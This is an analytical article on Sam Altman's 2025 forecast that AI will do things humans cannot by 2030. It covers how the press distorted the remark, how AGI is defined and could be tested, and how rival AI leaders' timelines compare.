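# Sam Altman's forecast that AI will surpass humans by 2030

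## What did Altman say, and when?

Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said in Berlin in September 2025 that he would be "very surprised" if the world reached 2030 without AI models that do things people cannot do. In the same interview he said he could easily imagine AI doing 30 to 40 percent of the tasks in today's economy. Both remarks circulated again in June 2026, after Fortune magazine reran an article from the previous autumn. They were often presented as a new forecast and in stronger words, such as that AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030 or will beat people at almost everything.

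When Altman spoke in Berlin in September 2025, OpenAI's newest model was GPT-5, and he was guessing about successors that nobody outside the company had used. He also spoke of what would be plausible "in another couple of years", which meant about 2027. A reader who thinks he said it in June 2026 would take him to mean 2028.

### Altman, OpenAI and some terms

Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that backs very young start-ups, from 2014 to 2019. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, while still in that job. It began as a nonprofit laboratory that aimed to build general-purpose AI for the benefit of everyone, according to the short biography in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024). OpenAI still has a nonprofit but is now also a large commercial business. The release of its chatbot, ChatGPT, set off the current race between AI companies. Altman's company sells the technology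 whose progress he forecasts, which is a good reason to check his dates but doesn't make them wrong.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Scaling means improving such models with more data, more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and more computing power, either in training or while the model works on an answer.

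Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ a good deal. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability. Speakers differ on which abilities it must exceed and by how much, as Altman and his interviewer in Berlin did.

### The Berlin interview

Altman had come to Berlin for the Axel Springer Award, given by the German media group of that name, which announced the presentation on 24 September 2025. Other winners include Jeff Bezos, Tim Berners-Lee, Elon Musk and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, according to TheWrap's *Peter Thiel, Who Secretly Bankrolled Gawker Lawsuit, to Receive Axel Springer Award*. Jan Philipp Burgard, editor-in-chief of the group's newspaper Die Welt, interviewed him, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman predicts Artificial General Intelligence by 2030*, published that week.

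Axel Springer was OpenAI's business partner as well as Altman's host. Fortune reported in December 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay the group to use its content in training AI models. Burgard began by calling Altman a genius, but later raised less comfortable subjects, including the charge that OpenAI had neglected safety as it changed from a nonprofit to a commercial company.

Politico Magazine, part of the same reporting network, published an edited English version, *When Sam Altman Predicts a ‘Superintelligence’ Might Arrive*. A recording of the broadcast is on Dailymotion, with most of Burgard's questions in German and Altman's answers in English. The article and the recording agree closely on the passages that later became famous, so there is little doubt about what Altman said.

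Burgard asked when there would be a superintelligence smarter than humans in all respects. Altman didn't answer directly. He said that GPT-5 was already smarter than he was in many ways, and probably smarter than many other people, but that it still failed at a lot of things humans do easily. He expected this to be "the course of things for a while", with systems superb at some tasks and poor at others, and people supplying insight and creativity.

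Altman then said he thought progress would stay very steep, and that within a couple of years AI might plausibly make "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own". To him, that would start to feel like "something we could properly call superintelligence".

Altman's test is much easier to pass than Burgard's. A system that found theorems no mathematician could find, but could not reliably run a small office, would pass only Altman's.

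Burgard tried again and asked for the year. Altman declined to name one, saying that the climb would be steep but that he had learned repeatedly how hard it was to say that something would happen in a particular month or year. He then made the widely quoted statement that by the end of the decade, by 2030, he would be very surprised not to have models that "are extraordinarily capable and do things that we ourselves cannot do".

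That commits him to less than it seems to. He gave 2030 as the latest he would expect such models, not as his best guess. Someone who expects them in 2027 would also be very surprised if they didn't exist by 2030. "Very surprised" implies a high probability, but he put no number on it. He also did not say how many things the models would do that humans cannot, or which ones. Chess programs have long done something no human can do, so he must have meant more than that, but "extraordinarily capable" is the only clue to how much more.

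On their own, Altman's words could mean anything from AI that does some important things no human can do to AI that outperforms people at almost everything. The second reading is hard to reconcile with his answer a minute earlier, which described machines that excel at some things and struggle with others.

He then made another forecast, which Politico Magazine's version leaves out. On the recording, he says he would also be surprised if progress in 2026 were not about as fast as in 2024 and 2025, so by the end of 2026 he expected models that "if we had them today, would be quite surprising". This may be the easiest of his Berlin statements to check, because it set a deadline fifteen months away and gave a pace to compare with.

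A second copy of the recording, on Dailymotion, has an automatic transcript that omits "by 2030", so the forecast appears there without a date. The other transcript and Politico Magazine's text both include the words.

### Tasks and jobs

The 30 to 40 percent figure came from a separate exchange. Burgard said many experts expect whole occupations, from accountants to bank advisers, to disappear, and asked what percentage of today's jobs would vanish in the foreseeable future.

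Altman again changed the question, saying it was more useful to think about the percentage of tasks than the percentage of jobs. He expected a lot of change within 30 years, but said jobs always change over that length of time. He recalled reading that about half the jobs in a society turn over every 75 years even without AI, and he expected the turnover to speed up. He said many existing jobs would go away entirely and new ones would replace them.

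A task is one unit of work within a job. An accountant reconciles ledgers, answers clients' emails, prepares tax returns and talks a nervous business owner through a bad year. Automating some of these tasks does not necessarily eliminate the accountant's job.

The share of tasks AI does can differ from the share of jobs it replaces. Suppose an economy has ten workers, each with ten equally large tasks. If AI takes over four tasks in every job, it does 40 percent of the tasks, and all ten people may still have work, perhaps with different duties. If it takes over every task in four of the jobs and none in the rest, it still does 40 percent of the tasks, but four people have no work left. Altman's wording was nearer to the first case, because he asked what share of the tasks in "everyone's job" AI would do, but he did not rule out the second.

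Altman said he could "easily imagine a world" in which AI does 30 or 40 percent of the tasks that happen in the economy today, "in the not very distant future". This is slightly weaker than a prediction, and he gave no year. The 2030 date comes from his earlier answer to a different question, about AI's capabilities, so the claim that he expects AI to do 40 percent of tasks by 2030 wrongly combines the two answers. His percentage also refers only to today's tasks, so it would not count new tasks that exist because of AI.

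### How an old interview became a new forecast

Fortune (2025) published its story on the interview on 26 September 2025, under the headline "Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030". The reporter, Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez, quoted the Berlin remarks almost exactly, but the headline paraphrased them and overstated Altman's claim. He had talked about models that do things people can't, and did not say they would surpass human intelligence as a whole.

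In November, Fortune China reprinted the article as *山姆·奥尔特曼:AI将在2030年前超越人类智力* (2025). The headline translates as "Sam Altman: AI will surpass human intelligence before 2030." Without the original's "thinks," it looks like a quotation.

On 21 June 2026 Fortune ran the story again. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, now placed the interview "in late 2025", and a line at the foot of the page gave the original publication date. So Fortune did disclose the article's age. A hurried reader could still miss it, because the revisions made other parts of the text sound current:

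- Models due "as soon as 2026" became models due "as soon as this year".
- The sentence about OpenAI's newest model being smarter than Altman disappeared from the body of the article.
- A remark by Elon Musk from June 2026, about money losing its relevance, took the place of his earlier forecast that AI would overtake the smartest human within about a year.

The Musk substitution left Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as the only rival with an earlier date, but the full headline still refers to Altman's "rival AI billionaires" expecting the moment even sooner. The update also left the words "this week" attached to comments Altman made at a data centre site in Texas in September 2025.

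The web address of the September article now leads to the June text, with the June date at the top. To someone following an old link to check when Altman spoke, Quiroz-Gutierrez's report therefore appears to date from the summer of 2026. The full September wording is still available in Fortune China, which printed the English original beneath the translation.

Other outlets went further than Fortune, some from the first week. The table compares Altman's remarks with how they were reported, including the caption in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Predicts AI Superintelligence by 2030, Warns of Job Disruptions* and a summary from the news site NewsBytes.

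| What Altman said in Berlin | What it became | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| He would be very surprised if by 2030 no models did things people cannot do | AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030 (Fortune's headline) | Unspecified "things" became intelligence in general |
| The same remark | AGI by 2030 (midian182) | He did not mention AGI when he gave the date |
| The same remark | AI will beat people at almost everything (NewsBytes) | Unspecified "things" became nearly all things |
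| He can easily imagine AI doing 30 to 40 percent of today's tasks, at no stated date | AI could replace 40 percent of human jobs worldwide (The Hans India) | Tasks became jobs, and the top of the range became the figure |
| By the end of 2026 there should be models that would look surprising from September 2025 | Models developed this year could be "quite surprising" (Quiroz-Gutierrez) | The comparison with September 2025 disappeared |

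"Superintelligence by 2030", which midian182 and The Hans India both used, is defensible, because Burgard had asked about superintelligence and Altman had just explained what he would count as such. It misleads mainly because most readers will take the word in Burgard's sense or a grander one. The AGI version is a clearer mistake, and midian182 made it worse by defining AGI as AI vastly smarter than humans, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence.

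The NewsBytes wording departs furthest from what Altman said about capabilities. It also resembles a phrase about Amodei in the Fortune article. A few lines below Altman's forecast, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Amodei believes AI will beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027. A summariser may have moved the phrase from Amodei to Altman. There is no proof of this, but it would explain why the claim attributed to Altman is so unlike his answer in Berlin.

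Altman's comments on whether AI might be dangerous were distorted in the same way. Burgard had quoted the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared humans facing a superintelligence to ants facing humans. Altman replied that his co-founder Ilya Sutskever had once expressed the hope that AGI would treat humanity like a loving parent. He called this a beautiful way to put it, then said that the question itself made AI sound too much like a person. He expected AI to be an enormously capable tool that could have unforeseen side effects. But midian182 wrote that Altman himself believes AGI will treat humanity like a loving parent.

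### The Stanford talk

A second set of remarks, which did date from 2026, circulated at the same time. A video of Altman speaking to CS153, a Stanford University course, appeared on 15 June, six days before Fortune's rerun.

Altman had given the talk some weeks earlier. In it he says that a model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős "yesterday". OpenAI (2026) announced that result, which concerns distances between points in a plane, on 20 May, so he probably spoke on or about 21 May. He may have used "yesterday" loosely or counted from something other than the announcement, but a date in mid-June would be hard to reconcile with that remark.

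Altman was discussing whether LLMs can keep improving through scaling. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports that betting against this now seemed "quite misguided" to him, and that he blamed researchers who had been too sure of what scaling could not do. He was answering critics such as Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who has called LLMs a dead end. Altman granted that world models, learned internal models of how the physical world behaves, matter for purposes such as robotics. But he argued that LLMs had already passed human intelligence in some areas, and he took the Erdős result as proof that they are "capable of figuring out new knowledge". He also said LLMs "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that call for a lot of judgement.

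The Decoder's report of the talk gives no date by which AI will overtake humans. In Berlin in September 2025, Altman had expected new discoveries by AI to become plausible in a couple of years. At the talk eight months later, he told students that LLMs could clearly produce new knowledge. His view that machines are ahead of people in some areas and well behind in others had hardly changed.

### Later statements in 2026

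In late July, Altman went further than he had in Berlin, telling the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune defines the singularity as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. Others use the word for a period of runaway technological change, and it is unclear from his casual remark which he meant.

On 2 December, Altman said that nothing people know of anywhere would be as smart as the models OpenAI builds next, and that these would help make scientific discoveries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). This claim is bolder than the one he made in Berlin, and it concerns the company's next models rather than AI in 2030.

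## What would count as AI surpassing humans?

Altman's Berlin forecast could come true in a modest way or in one that would upend the economy, and the headlines rarely made clear which they meant. Three readings cover most of the range:

- On the weak reading, by 2030 AI does some important things no human can do.
- On the middle reading, by 2030 AI outperforms people at most economically valuable tasks.
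- On the strong reading, by 2030 AI outperforms people at almost everything.

Altman's words fit the weak reading best. Models would "do things that we ourselves cannot do" even if they did only some such things, and his example was scientific discovery. He was still talking this way a year later. At a preview of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, he said he expected it to be the first to invent new things "in a way that matters", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). He also told Axios that models were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities", which is a weaker claim than "most".

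The middle reading has less support. It is compatible with "extraordinarily capable" and resembles OpenAI's official definition of AGI, but Altman didn't mention that definition when he gave the date. His figure of 30 to 40 percent of tasks falls short of "most". The figure doesn't rule out this reading, though, because it concerns how much work AI will do, and a firm may keep paying a person for years after a machine could do the work better.

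The strong reading rests largely on Burgard's question, which was about a superintelligence "smarter than humans in all respects". Altman answered without accepting that description, though he has come closer to it elsewhere. Windows Central reported that on the Big Technology Podcast he suggested calling a system superintelligent once it could do better than any person as president of the United States, head of a major company or head of a very large laboratory. According to Angelo (2026), he said in New Delhi in February 2026 that a superintelligence would be able to run a major company better than any executive "at some point on its development curve", which leaves the date open.

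### Why a calculator isn't enough

A pocket calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers faster than any human, so on a careless version of the weak reading, the forecast came true decades ago.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, separates narrow systems, built for a clearly scoped set of tasks, from general ones. It puts calculator software at Level 0, "No AI". The top level for narrow systems already includes AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists, and the chess program Stockfish.

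AlphaFold satisfies the weak reading even with the word "important" added, because protein structures matter a great deal to biology. It was already years old when Altman spoke in Berlin. The forecast is therefore informative only if it also requires generality, meaning that one model, not built for the purpose, does important things beyond human reach in more than one field.

Whether humans "cannot" do something also depends on their tools and time. Few people can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, but almost anyone can with paper and enough time. A reader commenting on Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, a comparison of the main definitions, points out that a mathematician can do far more with a pencil than without one, and far more again with good software. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans being compared with AI should have tools. For discoveries, the fair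 comparison is surely with specialists who have their normal equipment and years to work.

### The formal definitions

The best-known definition close to the middle reading is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify which humans, at what cost, or whether plumbing and nursing count. "Most" is also unclear, since measuring it by number of tasks could give a different answer from measuring it by share of wages.

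Commentators have filled these gaps with demanding standards. Todd takes the Charter to mean that an employer would prefer the AI for almost any job. Morris and colleagues equate OpenAI's threshold with the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, they also suspect that it did not have physical work in mind.

OpenAI has not made the definition more precise. An older page on its website, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans", and *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) uses the term AGI without defining it. On the podcast, Altman said of AGI that "we never defined that", although the Charter does define it.

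What counted as AGI once had financial consequences, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to change once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies handled this. Their 2023 agreement reportedly set the threshold at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they assigned an expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI, but The Decoder found no public criteria for the panel to apply. New terms in April 2026 appear to have ended the clause. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", which *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) described as a historical claim rather than a test result.

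Google DeepMind's levels are more exact about the comparison group. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill, so a model's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. It doesn't have to do physical work, meet a cost condition or be in use. Showing that it can do the tasks is enough. A September 2025 revision renamed the 99th-percentile level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" and still listed Competent AGI as not yet achieved.

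However, the levels come without a test. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100 percent, and they don't name the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the framework only partial marks for testability for this reason. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a different criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object that the framework treats generality as all or nothing and propose five degrees of it.

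*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, comes closer to a test. It divides cognition into ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition. AI systems and a representative sample of adults would do the same unpublished tasks, and outsiders would check the results. A system might then score above the human median on all ten faculties, reach the 99th percentile on all ten, or fall below the median on at least one.

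The sample is adults with at least an upper secondary education, so "median" is a much lower bar here than in the levels. Someone with average reasoning ability in the general population is probably not an average engineer. The protocol also isn't ready to use, because good tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) are still scarce.

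In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system with no long-term memory could score 90 percent and still be like a brilliant person with amnesia.

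According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the test by Hendrycks and colleagues ignores cost and economic value and leaves out six physical or sensory domains that psychologists include in the underlying theory of human abilities. In August 2026, the project's website still listed GPT-5's 57 percent as the latest score, which is a poor guide to current models. GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, an ability that the researchers link to the ARC-AGI puzzles. By September, ARC Prize was listing scores of 95 percent or more for GPT-6.

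Surveys of AI researchers use the most demanding definitions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined high-level machine intelligence as achieved when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Stewart and colleagues kept that wording in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also asked about full automation of labor, which applies the same standard to every occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible, not what employers have adopted.

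A machine that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all jobs, yet respondents put the two milestones more than sixty years apart. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They suggested, among other possibilities, that people picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks.

| Definition | People to beat | How much work | Cheaper than people? | Physical work |
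|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | Not required | Not required |
| Superhuman general AI (Morris and colleagues) | Everyone | Most cognitive tasks | Not required | Not required |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | Not required | Excluded |
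| High-level machine intelligence | "Human workers", skill unspecified | Every task | Required | Included |
| Full automation of labor | "Human workers", skill unspecified | Every occupation | Required | Included |

Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. This definition adds a cost condition to the strong reading.

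### One model, several verdicts

Imagine an economy with only ten tasks, each accounting for a tenth of all wages. A model attempts them without supervision, and its results look like this:

| Task | Share of the task's human workers it beats | Cheaper than a worker? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a new theorem | 100% | Yes |
| Design an enzyme | 100% | No |
| Write a piece of software | 93% | Yes |
| Translate a contract | 88% | Yes |
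| Prepare a tax return | 80% | Yes |
| Answer a customer's complaint | 65% | Yes |
| Plan an advertising campaign | 60% | No |
| Run a three-month project | 20% | No |
| Rewire a house | 0% | No |
| Nurse a frail patient | 0% | No |

The model beats the median worker on seven tasks out of ten, so it satisfies the Charter if "humans" means ordinary workers. If it must also be cheaper, it succeeds on only five, which is not most of them. It beats a worker at the 99th percentile on two. Whether it satisfies the middle reading therefore depends on details that the Charter omits.

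Google DeepMind's levels exclude the wiring and the nursing. The model beats the median on seven of the remaining eight tasks, so if it is also good at learning new skills, it is a Competent AGI. It is not an Expert AGI, because it reaches the 90th percentile on only three of the eight.

This table can't be used to work out a score on the Hendrycks test, because that test measures abilities such as memory and vision directly. But if the model did badly on the three-month project because it couldn't retain what it learned in the first week, it might score zero on memory storage. It would then fall short of AGI however well it did on everything else.

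The model doesn't qualify as high-level machine intelligence, because a single failure rules that out. It also falls short of full automation of labor, because machines could take over only five of the ten tasks if each were a whole occupation. It fails the strong reading too, since seven out of ten isn't almost everything, even against average workers. It comfortably passes the weak reading if the theorem and the enzyme matter.

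### Tests for the end of 2030

Altman said "by the end of this decade, so, by 2030", which could mean either of two dates. Most people end the 2020s on 31 December 2029, which fits the strict sense of "by 2030", before that year begins. But many use "by 2030" to include the year itself, and anyone who counts decades from the year 1 would end this one on 31 December 2030. The October 2025 deal is clearer, since under it some of Microsoft's rights could last "through 2030". The tests proposed here use 31 December 2030, the date most generous to Altman. If a system first passed during 2030, a strict reader could still say his forecast was off by up to a year.

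The weak reading should require a general-purpose model to have produced important results in at least two unrelated fields, so that results in mathematics alone wouldn't be enough. Specialists should have tried and failed to get those results for at least ten years, and independent experts should have confirmed them. People may set the problem and check the answer, but not supply the main ideas. Ten years of failure doesn't prove that no human could have succeeded, though it is hard to think of better evidence. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture that Altman mentioned at Stanford could plausibly count as the mathematics result.

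Testing the middle reading would take a large experiment. Researchers would sample tasks from across the economy in proportion to the wages paid for them, and give the same tasks to AI systems and to experienced workers with their usual tools. Graders would not know whose work they were judging. AI would pass if, unsupervised and at no greater cost, it beat the median worker on tasks that carry more than half of all wages. The researchers should report the result both with and without physical work, because including it can change the result. The imaginary model above fails when all ten tasks count, because it wins only five, but passes when only the eight cognitive tasks count, because five is more than half of eight.

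Altman's own test of superintelligence would be a poor way to check the strong reading, because no country is likely to make an AI model president and the three jobs in it involve almost no manual work. A better test would repeat the wage-weighted experiment with physical tasks included and the top 1 percent of each occupation as opponents, and would require AI to win on work that accounts for 95 percent of wages. The exact percentage is a matter of judgement, but "almost everything" can't allow many exceptions.

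Testers should then spend several months looking for things that most adults can do and the system can't. Morris and colleagues propose this kind of search to show that a system has not reached a given level. Testers could run the protocol from Burnell and colleagues first, since it takes less work. A system that scores below the median adult on any of the ten faculties is very unlikely to beat the best people at almost everything.

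## How does his date compare with other AI leaders' dates?

According to a June 2026 Fortune headline, Altman expects AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030 and his "rival AI billionaires" expect it even sooner. This is roughly right for Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both given earlier dates. But the evidence in the article doesn't establish it, and their dates are mostly for something harder to achieve than what Altman forecast in Berlin.

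To support the comparison, Quiroz-Gutierrez cited Amodei's supposed belief that AI will beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027 and Musk's comment about money losing its relevance. Musk's comment doesn't include a date for AI overtaking people. Quiroz-Gutierrez didn't cite two other AI billionaires, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

Amodei made the remark in January 2025, in a Wall Street Journal interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. "I don't know if it'll be 2027," he said, according to Windows Central. He thought it could plausibly take longer, though not much longer, for AI to become better than almost all humans at almost everything. Eventually, AI would be better than all humans at everything, "even robotics". Quiroz-Gutierrez gave the date in Fortune as "by 2027" and linked to an Ars Technica report of the interview. The headline of that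 report, as preserved in Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'*, gave it as "shortly after 2027".

### Amodei and the country of geniuses

Amodei later described his forecast more exactly in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do working remotely at a computer, and it can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

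This definition goes far beyond the weak reading of Altman's forecast. It comes close to the strong reading for work done at a computer, but it doesn't require a machine that can do physical work such as rewiring a house.

Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further off. He saw a "decent chance" of it in one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few. He gave numbers in February 2026, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was 90 percent sure of it within ten years, and later said "99%, 95%". His hunch was one to two years, maybe one to three, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing". Counting from the interview, he saw roughly even odds of powerful AI by some point between early 2027 and early 2029.

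Amodei's main reason for his date is that AI has improved predictably for over a decade as developers added computing power and training. He also thinks AI is speeding up its own development. In February he guessed that coding models made Anthropic's work 15 to 20 percent faster overall, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. By the autumn he thought this effect was much stronger, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation.

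His long-run technical doubts were mostly about work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also allowed for shocks, such as a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories.

Amodei allows for uncertainty about the year when he runs Anthropic. Patel asked him why the company wasn't buying far more computing power if a "country of geniuses" was so near. Amodei answered that a company that planned its purchases for mid-2027 could go bankrupt if that level of AI arrived in mid-2028. He was also unsure how quickly customers would start paying for it.

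Amodei's dates have slipped somewhat. He told Patel that in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he had guessed 2026, maybe 2027. Another of his essays from 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, pointed to 2027 or 2028, since he thought powerful AI likely if scaling laws, the regular gains from more computing power, continued "for only a year or two longer". In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he described AI as surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". That description easily meets Altman's weaker forecast, but a country of geniuses would have to surpass humans in most fields at once.

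### Musk's moving dates

Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, has made two series of forecasts, and both have moved.

The first is about AI overtaking individual people. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025 (Chris Morris, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, 2024). At the end of 2025, the best models still failed at things most people find easy. That December, Musk said "I think we'll hit AGI in 2026" (Business Chief, *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*). At Davos on 22 January 2026 (date from PPC Land, 2026), he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and that he would say "no later than next year" (NDTV, 2026).

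On 31 August he posted that by the end of 2027 AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level", but he excluded work that involves "shaping atoms". *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026), a Russian news report published three weeks later, attributed to him the forecast that AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest.

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) complained that Musk had simply pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. Marcus is right about the date, but Musk also changed the forecast itself. People could argue indefinitely about whether AI had met the earlier standard, "smarter than any one human", but a single ordinary computer task that AI does worse than people would disprove the August version.

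Musk's second series of forecasts, on when AI will overtake humanity as a whole, moved about two years later between April 2024 and July 2026. In April 2024 he expected AI's total computing to exceed that of all humans in five years, so around 2029. In December 2025 he was confident that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and at Davos a month later he said "2030 or 2031, call it 5 years from now". *Elon Musk* (2026), from the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, reports that in July 2026 he told The Economist it would take about five years, which would be around 2031.

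He explained the 2024 forecasts by citing many breakthroughs in software and the growth in AI hardware, which he put at tenfold every year, if not every six to nine months. It is hard to tell from either reason which human abilities AI would match first.

Musk has also said that the event has already happened. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he posted "We are in the Singularity" in July, and that Altman made a similar remark. On 22 November Musk declared that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to a Ticker News item that a forum user reposted in *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with a forecast for 2027 or 2028 made two months earlier. In the same item he welcomes people to the singularity because of a claimed safety improvement in Tesla's driving software, so he may be using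 the word loosely.

### Hassabis and Suleyman

Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind for 15 years and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, doesn't fit Fortune's headline. He gives AGI about a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030, according to The AI Corner, a newsletter that summarised his 2026 conversation with the computer scientist Wendy Hall. Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions* (2026) also reported that, around the time of Google's I/O conference that year, he expected AGI by 2030.

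Kostov's *Google DeepMind CEO, Demis Hassabis, on AGI by 2030*, notes on another interview, gives his date as 2030 "plus or minus a year". The fifty-fifty odds are a better guide to what he believes than this more precise-sounding date, because they leave as much chance of AGI after 2030 as before it. Kostov's notes also list what Hassabis thinks is unsolved: understanding how the physical world works, memory, consistency, and continual learning, which is learning that continues after training ends.

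Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, appears to have set one of the shortest deadlines. According to a Fortune headline listed beside Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026), he gave it 18 months "for all white-collar work to be automated by AI". Counted from 2026, that period would end between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The headline is weak evidence that he said "all", especially since Fortune's headline about Altman overstated Altman's remarks.

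| Who, and when | Event predicted | Date | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, September 2025 | Models do things humans cannot | By 2030 | "Very surprised" otherwise |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | Perhaps 2027, or somewhat later | Unsure of the year |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Country of geniuses in a data center | 2027 to early 2029 | About 50% |
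| Amodei, February 2026 | The same | Within ten years | 90% or more |
| Amodei, later in 2026 | The same | A year or two more of scaling | "Likely", if scaling laws hold |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 (passed) | "Probably" |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | "Might" for 2026 |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | None given |
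| Musk, September 2026 | AI ahead of people in all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | None given |
| Musk, July 2026 | AI exceeds all of humanity's intelligence | About 2031 | None given |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AGI | By 2030 | About 50% |
| Suleyman, 2026 | All white-collar work automated | Within 18 months | None given |

### Which gaps are about timing?

Part of the gap between Altman and his rivals comes from comparing different kinds of date. Altman gave 2030 as the latest date by which he would expect extraordinarily capable models, while Amodei's one to three years was a hunch that he gave even odds. The closest Altman came to a best guess was saying that discoveries beyond human reach would become plausible in "another couple of years", or about 2027. Amodei's early dates fall at about the same time, but he expects far more by then, since proving unsolved theorems is only one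 item in his definition of powerful AI.

The forecasts by Amodei, Musk and Suleyman are closer to each other than the table might suggest. All three are about work done at a computer, and their dates cluster in 2027 and 2028. The event Suleyman predicts should happen last, because firms have to adopt a system before it automates anything. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei gives AI one to two years to become more capable than everyone, but one to five years to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs. Altman gave no date in Berlin for AI taking over most office work, so his forecast doesn't show that he expects it later than they do.

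Amodei told Patel that robotics would take "another year or two" after the country of geniuses, which he expected in one to three years. Together, those estimates give a range of early 2028 to early 2031. On the strong reading, which includes physical work such as nursing and wiring, even the rival with the best-documented early date therefore allows for AI surpassing humans after 2030. Musk's August forecast excluded physical work, and his September forecast about "all fields" may or may not have included it.

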